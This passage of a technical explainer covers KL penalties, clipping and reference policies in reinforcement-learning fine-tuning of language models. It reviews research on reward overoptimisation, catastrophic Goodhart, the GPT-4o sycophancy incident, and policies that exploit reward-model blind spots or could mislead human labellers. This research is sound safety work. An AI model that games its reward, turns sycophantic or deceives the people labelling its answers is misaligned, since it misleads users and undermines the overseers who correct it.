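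The classic recipe subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. GRPO estimates the divergence for each token as π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1. In the earlier example, where training changed the probabilities of two replies from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.095 for the first reply and 0.584 for the second. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.19 nats, the same divergence as before.

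This estimate is never negative, unlike the plain log-ratio, but DeepSeek later found that the estimate's gradient was biased. The gradient becomes extremely large for tokens that are much less probable under the policy than under the reference, which can destabilise training. DeepSeek corrected the bias in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

### Two different restraints

Clipping and the reference penalty both keep a policy close to an earlier version of itself, so people often confuse them. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the latest batch, which changes during training, while the reference penalty compares it with a fixed model from before reinforcement learning. The KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested measures divergence from the previous policy, so it serves the same purpose as clipping.

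Small steps can add up to a large change. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise by about 20% per batch, so a token that starts at 0.01 could reach 0.95 after 25 batches. Only a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference discourages the total change.

An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) supports limiting each update. The researchers trained models from scratch with GRPO, gave a reward only at the end of each answer and reused each batch for several updates. Without a KL penalty towards the policy that produced the rollouts, the error rate rose during training. The experiment provides little evidence about a penalty towards a fixed reference, because these models had no separate reference policy.

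### Published recipes

DeepSeek's reasoning models kept both restraints but made them very loose. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used a KL weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath. The first of these models, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy.

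For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, DeepSeek set ε to 10. The lower limit on the ratio is then −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The upper limit takes effect only if a token becomes more than eleven times as probable within one batch. DeepSeek reported that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

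*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) removed the KL penalty. It used PPO to train base models with 7 and 32 billion weights, mostly on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. With the smaller model, training without a KL term gave a higher average score on three maths and science benchmarks than training with one in either the loss or the reward. The paper argues that the penalty slows training, uses compute and adds settings to tune.

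They also set ε to 0.2, but they made only one policy update per batch. The policy being updated was still the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had essentially no effect. With neither restraint really active, the run relied on fresh rollouts and a very low learning rate, and it remained stable.

*DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty for a different reason. It argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. This argument is weak, since a large change can still be harmful, and other researchers have found that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to stay near their starting point even without a penalty. A better justification is that DAPO bases its reward on an automatic check of the final answer, so there is less need to keep the policy near the texts on which a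 reward model is reliable.

Developers may also remove the KL penalty for practical reasons. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths questions, removed it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of their two graphics processors.

| Recipe | Weight of the KL penalty | Limit on each update | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | One update per batch | 64 |
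| *DeepSeek-R1*, first RL stage | 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | ε = 10 | 16 |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | None | ε = 0.2, one update per batch | 64 |
| *GLM-5* (2026), reasoning stage | None | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | 32 |

The newest reports also differ on the KL penalty. DeepSeek varied its strength by subject for *DeepSeek-V3.2* and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. Zhipu AI removed the penalty from the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* "to accelerate RL improvement". Research on agents, models that act through tools over many steps, also differs. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) treats a KL term towards the frozen base model as typical, while the experiments in *SPO++* (2026) use neither a KL penalty nor a moving reference.

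KL divergence is now also used as a training objective in on-policy distillation. The model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a second model (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for each token. Training reduces the divergence between the two models' probabilities. The student gets a target at every position, as in supervised fine-tuning, but on text it wrote itself.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists with GRPO and then merged the abilities of more than ten teachers into one model this way. The KL term in the merging stage pulls the model towards policies that reinforcement learning has already changed. Zhipu AI ended GLM-5's training with a similar stage, using earlier versions of the model as teachers to recover skills that successive rounds of reinforcement learning had eroded. A separate repair stage therefore partly replaces the reference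 penalty used in the classic recipe.

DeepSeek also replaced the classic reward model in V4. For tasks without an automatic check, the policy itself grades answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. The company introduced no new algorithm for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and credited essentially all gains from this stage to better training tasks and environments.

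### What replacing the reference does

A fixed reference gives a simple bound on how far the policy can move. The starting policy has zero penalty, so if a trained policy does better on the penalised objective, its penalty cannot exceed its gain in expected reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, its KL divergence from the reference is at most 1/β, which is 25 nats at β = 0.04 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The 1,000-nat bound excludes very little.

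Once developers replace the reference, even this bound applies only to the time since the last replacement. Suppose training reaches the optimum for one reference, and the developers then make that optimum the new reference. The next optimum multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential factors again:

after k periods: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(k × r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for the original reference with β divided by k. In the earlier example of three replies to a student, the flattering reply's probability at β = 1 is 0.12 after one period, 0.59 after two (the same as after one period at β = 0.5), and 0.99 after four. If developers keep replacing the reference indefinitely, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring answer, as it would without a penalty.

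We also can't bound the total divergence by adding up the divergence in each period. In this example, the first two periods have divergences of 0.3 and 0.7 nats, but the policy ends up 2.2 nats from the original reference.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400. If each period had reached its optimum, the result would match training against a fixed reference with a β of about 0.00004. This number is only an illustration, because a real run falls well short of the optimum and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact optimum. But it shows that a regularly replaced reference limits how fast a policy moves, much as clipping does over a shorter period, but not where it ends up.

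DeepSeek did this deliberately, because a reasoning model may need to change a lot over thousands of steps and the company wanted to allow that while keeping training stable. An iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also replaced the reference, but it retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers at the same time. Doing both makes sense because the range of texts on which the reward model is reliable then shifts with the policy.

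### How long the rollouts are

Ouyang and colleagues limited InstructGPT's answers to about 1,000 tokens, and DeepSeek set a limit of 1,024 for DeepSeekMath. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of training, and up to 65,536 after that. Its accuracy and the length of its answers both jumped when the limit rose. Typical answers are shorter than these limits. In the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek collected for a later round of supervised fine-tuning of R1, the maths examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, the code examples 7,400 and the general requests 1,400.

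Agent training can involve even longer sequences, since one rollout may include many rounds of commands and results. DeepSeek built the training system for V4 to handle sequences of up to a million tokens, though typical sequences are shorter.

A KL penalty can grow with the length of an answer, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up. Suppose a policy makes each token of its answer 1% more probable than the reference model does. The total log-ratio is about 1 over 100 tokens and about 300 over 30,000 tokens. If the penalty is part of the reward and β = 0.04, the short answer loses 0.04 points and the long one loses 12, while a correct answer earns only one point. DeepSeek noted that this kind of penalty may discourage long answers.

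GRPO as defined in *DeepSeekMath* averages the KL penalty over an answer's tokens instead, so a long answer is penalized no more than a short one with the same divergence per token. But the total divergence can then grow with length. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 1 nat over 100 tokens and 300 nats over 30,000.

### One score for thousands of actions

Giving every token in an answer the same score becomes a bigger problem as rollouts get longer, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the rollout has 100 tokens or 30,000. If a model tries a mistaken approach, notices the error and reaches the correct answer, GRPO reinforces the mistaken passage along with the correction.

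PPO's value model predicts the final reward at each point, which could in principle separate good passages from bad ones. DeepSeek found this especially difficult for long reasoning, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. Another option is to score each step, as DeepSeek tried in *DeepSeekMath*. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This requires a second reward model that can score unfinished work.

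PPO's λ setting also affects how far credit travels. It controls how much the advantage of an early token depends directly on later results rather than on the value model's predictions. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the final reward's direct influence on a token 100 positions earlier shrinks to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At λ = 1 it does not shrink. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that λ = 1 trained faster and more stably, and DeepSeek found that setting λ to 1 brought PPO's performance close to GRPO's on a set of maths problems.

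A single long rollout can also hold up a whole batch. For agent tasks, Zhipu AI therefore had GLM-5 generate rollouts continuously while separate processors updated the weights. The rollouts in a batch may then come from several older versions of the policy. To limit each update, the training program compares each token's current probability with the probability recorded when the model generated it.

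Interruptions can also bias training. If a system restarts unfinished rollouts from scratch, short ones are more likely to finish, and the model learns from too many short answers. DeepSeek avoided this in V4 by saving every token as the model produced it, so that an interrupted rollout could resume where it stopped.

### Why long episodes reward planning

An episode is everything the model does before it receives its final score. In single-turn chat training, the episode is one reply, and nothing the model writes can affect a later exchange with the user. An agent that repairs software may read several files, run the tests, change the code and rerun the tests before a program checks the result. Reading a file brings no reward of its own, but the policy gradient makes it more probable if the rollouts that include it succeed more often. Training can therefore reinforce actions that help only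 much later in the episode.

Another setting, the discount factor γ, determines how much a delayed reward counts. With γ = 0.999 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away counts for less than 0.01% of its value. Open-Reasoner-Zero used γ = 1, which gives a late reward its full value, and found that lower values shortened the model's answers and limited its performance. GRPO in its usual form has no discount, so the first action of a long episode receives as much credit as the last.

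Developers have also created many more of these tasks. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 25,000 coding tasks and 50,000 search tasks for agents, and Zhipu AI built more than 10,000 software and terminal environments for GLM-5. This training directly rewards planning within an episode, but that does not establish whether it also leads a model to pursue reward beyond the episode.

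## How well does the penalty protect against a flawed reward?

Developers add the KL penalty because a reward model is reliable only on texts similar to those it was trained on. If training goes too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. How much the penalty helps depends mainly on how large the reward model's worst errors are and how rare the misjudged answers were before reinforcement learning began.

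### Measuring overoptimisation

Using human judgements to track quality through dozens of training runs is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores defined the true quality of every answer. This was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

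They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

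best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the policy has lost its whole gain once the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gain peaks at 106 nats and is gone by 786.

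Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger divergence. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which can be true within its data but false for much longer answers. Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would rise half as much as the proxy score rather than fall.

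### Did the KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty in one set of runs. At any given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Early stopping is useful, but real training has no gold score to show when to stop. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their result for the penalty might be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth in divergence, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

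They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. A policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the gold score or the reward model's score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. The number of nats that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

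Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

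Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which a policy chooses among answers with independent, normally distributed rewards. In this model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by about 2.3 nats.

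Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). A curve in √(ln M) explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in ln M did almost as well, so the experiment mainly rules out faster growth, such as √M. Over that range, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so their budgets in nats may not carry over to PPO.

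### When a small divergence buys an enormous reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty can work in principle. They treat the proxy reward U as the true value V plus an error X. The crucial property is how fast the probability of a large error shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(s × x) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Stock returns are an example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

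Suppose rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within that divergence. To construct one, they pick a threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. These answers then add at least t × c/t = c to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The cost is approximately

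KL ≈ (c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. The table shows the KL penalty for raising the average reward by about 10 or more, first for a heavy tail (P(X > t) = 1/t³) and then for a light one (P(X > t) = e^(−t)).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Cost with the heavy tail (nats) | Cost with the light tail (nats) |
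|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true value is light-tailed, it can hardly change while the divergence is close to zero. The policy then earns a huge proxy reward but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Their proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. The formula for the penalised optimum doesn't apply here, because its normalising sum Z is infinite for every β, so whatever policy training reaches, another has a higher penalised reward.

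The opposite happens when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. The true value at the optimum then grows without limit as β falls towards zero, so a weaker penalty gives better answers.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row of the table, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in 10¹⁸ answers, so training would almost certainly never sample such an answer to reinforce. In the first row, it exceeds the threshold once in a million answers, and a large training run could sample that many.

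Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores on text written by a chat model. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. The best one scored only a few points above ordinary text and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

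Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of the true value, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the most likely reason gold scores fell even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. In their example, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers without error but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre answers, so as the minimum score for selection keeps rising, the average true value of the selected answers returns to where it started.

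Capping the reward rules out heavy tails, and an automatic check that gives 0 or 1 is already capped. But a cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Smaller errors can also do damage. In the earlier example of replies to a student, the reward model overrated flattery by only a few points.

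### The price of a rare answer

When training raises an answer's probability from p to q and scales all the other answers down in proportion, the divergence is

KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence of 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5), or 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats. Raising it to one in a hundred gives a divergence of only 0.08 nats, but a service that gives a million answers a day would then produce the rare answer 10,000 times a day instead of once.

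The reward advantage needed to make a rare answer common is also small. If all other answers have equal rewards, an answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model reaches a probability of one half at the optimum when its reward is higher by β × ln(10⁶), or 13.8β. That is 0.55 points at β = 0.04, the weight DeepSeek used for DeepSeekMath, and 0.014 points at β = 0.001, the weight it used for R1.

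Developers usually track the divergence averaged over prompts, so they can miss a large change on a rare kind of prompt. If the policy moves by 6.2 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and stays the same elsewhere, the average rises by about 0.0006 nats. With a fixed β, this averaging doesn't in itself weaken the penalty, because the reward is averaged in the same way and the best policy for each prompt stays the same. The averaging matters when developers use the divergence to detect problems or to limit how far the policy moves. The policy can stay within a strict average limit and still behave quite differently on the few prompts where the reward model is badly wrong.

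### Staying close to an imitation

Even a tight penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which imperfectly imitates what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this makes the penalty unreliable for very capable systems. Suppose the people whom developers trust would never take some action, but the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a million because the training data can't rule it out. A trained policy that takes the action half the time would then have a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from the reference policy, even though its divergence from the people would be infinite.

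Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that imitates them until a new kind of event occurs and then maximises reward. The two make identical predictions until that event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, and a policy can switch to its behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

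This penalty does not depend on how long the policy then acts or how safely the trusted people behaved. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. The policy played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The training method enforced a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation contains several silences. With 10 nats, the policy shifted toward the same behavior, but less successfully. GPT-3.5 preferred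 the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and to that of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silent turns were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. The distinction matters for GRPO, which averages its penalty over an answer's tokens.

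The experiment supports the claim that a policy can push a model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the more worrying claim that reward-maximising plans are simple enough to incur a small penalty too, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem describes an ideal predictor that no one can build. It is a reason to doubt that better imitation alone will make the penalty safe, but it gives no estimate of the risk in current models.

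One proposal is a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give it. If one of those models is correct, the trained policy diverges from the trusted people no more than it diverges from this reference, so limiting its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the people. The reference's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference policy for a language model.

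### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which a flawed reward affected a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

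The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

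Neither account gives a KL weight or mentions whether the training used a reference policy, so we can't conclude from this case that a KL penalty failed or that a stronger one would have helped. The case does show how a change in the mix of rewards can cause harm without any extreme error. Agreeable answers are already common in any chat model, so a policy can become much more agreeable without diverging much from the reference policy.

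OpenAI also missed the problem in testing. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward, so OpenAI was partly checking the proxy, in Gao and colleagues' terms, against itself.

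### Changing the penalty or the reward

One response is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that more heavily penalises making rare answers common. The chi-squared divergence is the sum over answers of π_ref × (π/π_ref − 1)². Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half gives a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, compared with a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. Wu and colleagues describe a penalty that adds the two divergences, and cite findings by Huang and others (2025) that it reduces overoptimisation.

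A chi-squared limit also works for some heavy-tailed rewards. By a standard inequality, the average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tailed reward in the table above has a finite standard deviation, so the trick that needed a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats would need an extremely large chi-squared divergence. But this penalty suppresses excellent rare answers as strongly as bad ones. Some other measures are worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, which adds up the probability moved, a policy can shift some probability to an action that trusted people would never take.

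A second approach changes the objective to allow for errors in the reward. Standard robust optimisation maximises the reward under the worst plausible reward function. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward function.

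Suppose two answers have proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the total error could be as large as 1. Ordinary reward maximisation always picks the first answer. The standard robust method gives each answer a probability of 0.5, regardless of which scored higher. Minimising regret gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which hedges against error but still favours the higher-scoring answer.

In training, the method becomes a bonus for answers that score well but are still improbable under the policy. It has no explicit KL penalty, though one version uses the KL divergence to decide how much error to allow for. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, standard robust optimisation reached a peak gold reward of only 0.79. PPO peaked at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27, while the regret-based method got to 1.43. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the gold reward came from another reward model, which served as the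 measure of true quality.

Developers can also repair the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a reward function that a person wrote and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward, then asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. Where the comparison contradicts the reward, the method favours corrections that lower the score of the worse behaviour. Elsewhere it keeps the correction near zero. It needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but the tests used control problems, where a few corrections may be enough, rather than language models.

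### Retraining the reward model

The usual fix for language models is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is b × d × ln k higher than with a single stage. This assumes a and b stay the same across stages.

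Retraining the reward model may not fix its flaws, because the policy now produces the training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the full gradient of the policy's objective has two parts: the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a term for how the policy's answers will change the reward model when developers retrain it. Standard training leaves out the second part, so the policy exploits the current reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

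New labels can't correct all such errors if the reward model has too little capacity to fit the true reward everywhere. In small experiments, collapse was particularly likely in that case. The proposed remedy adds an approximation of the missing part as a penalty on the policy. Gauthier and colleagues report that it prevented collapse in simple simulations and in training a Llama model with about a billion weights.

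The analysis assumes that the reward model has a single best fit and nearly reaches it between policy updates. The missing term also favours answers that would lead the retrained reward model to score the policy more highly. When the labels are accurate, this steers the policy towards answers that the current reward model underrates. If the policy can mislead the people labelling answers, the term could reward it for doing so.

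### What a KL bound guarantees

A limit on the KL divergence restricts how often a policy can do something that was rare under the reference policy. With a limit of 1 nat, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million can't become more than about 9.5% likely. The limit guarantees that an answer stays below 1% only if its reference probability is below about 10⁻⁴⁶. The same bounds apply to the combined probability of a category of answers, such as all those that contain a threat.

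A KL limit also restricts how much the true quality of answers can change, even if the reward model is completely wrong. Aouad and colleagues' proof starts from an inequality that holds for every positive number t when true rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ K/t + t × σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ × √(2K). Reversing the sign of the reward gives the same limit on losses. So a policy within 2 nats of the reference can be at most two standard deviations worse on average, and a policy within 8 nats can be at most four standard deviations worse.

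If true quality runs from 0 to 1, its average can change by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats, average quality can fall by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules out nothing, so the earlier bound of 25 nats, for rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.04, is too loose to protect average quality. These limits describe worst cases. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose for a long way before it fell, but it rose because the reward model was partly right, not because of the limit.

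The limit on quality also applies only to the average over prompts. An average divergence of 0.02 nats allows a divergence of 200 nats on one prompt in 10,000, which is enough for the trained model to always give an answer that had a probability of 10⁻⁸⁶ under the reference model.

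## Which behaviours come from earlier training and which from reinforcement learning?

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning give a model its knowledge and most of its habits. Reinforcement learning then changes how often the model gives answers it can already produce. This can also build new skills, usually by combining abilities the model already has. Traits that don't affect the reward may stay as they were or become more common.

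### Only sampled answers can earn a reward

A policy gradient reinforces an answer only if the model writes it during training. If each rollout solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of n rollouts contains at least one solution is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success when p = 0.1, and a 1.6% chance when p = 0.001. When p is one in a million, developers would need about 62,500 groups to expect a single success. GRPO learns nothing from a group without a success, so, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no reward to learn from.

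In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this limit with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so applying both to 72914 gives 29147 and then 59147. Qu trained three small language models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, but never on problems that combined the two. None of them solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 48%. The training logs show a possible reason, which is that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Training the other two models on a hundred worked examples raised their success rates to about 5% and 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 31% and 45% respectively.

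Partial credit can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce a particular film quote, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only an exact match earned a reward. When outputs that needed fewer edits to match the quote earned more reward, the success rate rose to nearly 50%.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

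Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.05, while the trained model solves half of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 99.9%.

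Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern across maths, coding and visual problems, in models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems a model could solve, which suggests that the limit comes from learning only from the model's own attempts.

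*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It sampled 64 answers from the base model for each of 29 problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once.

The two models can also differ in only a few of the tokens they choose. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion weights write answers to 120 competition problems. Wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, accounted for about a third of the gain. A method that made already probable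 answers more probable brought no consistent gain on these problems, so reinforcement learning had done more than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest counterexample in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, in which "ae" might shorten to "c" and "bc" to "a". The model learned single steps like these in pretraining, then reinforcement learning rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right symbol. The hard problems needed more single steps than fitted within the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably solve such problems within 16. Because the researchers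 knew the grammar, they could check that most of the shortcuts were valid.

This result is compatible with the sampling limit. Reinforcement learning first made single steps more reliable and only later made shortcuts common. If a solution needs two unusual moves, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the model will produce both only once in a million attempts. But if the first move alone helps on easier problems, training can make it common, and the full solution then appears about once in a thousand attempts. The starting model limits what reward can reinforce at first, but a good sequence of problems can let training reinforce solutions that were initially too rare.

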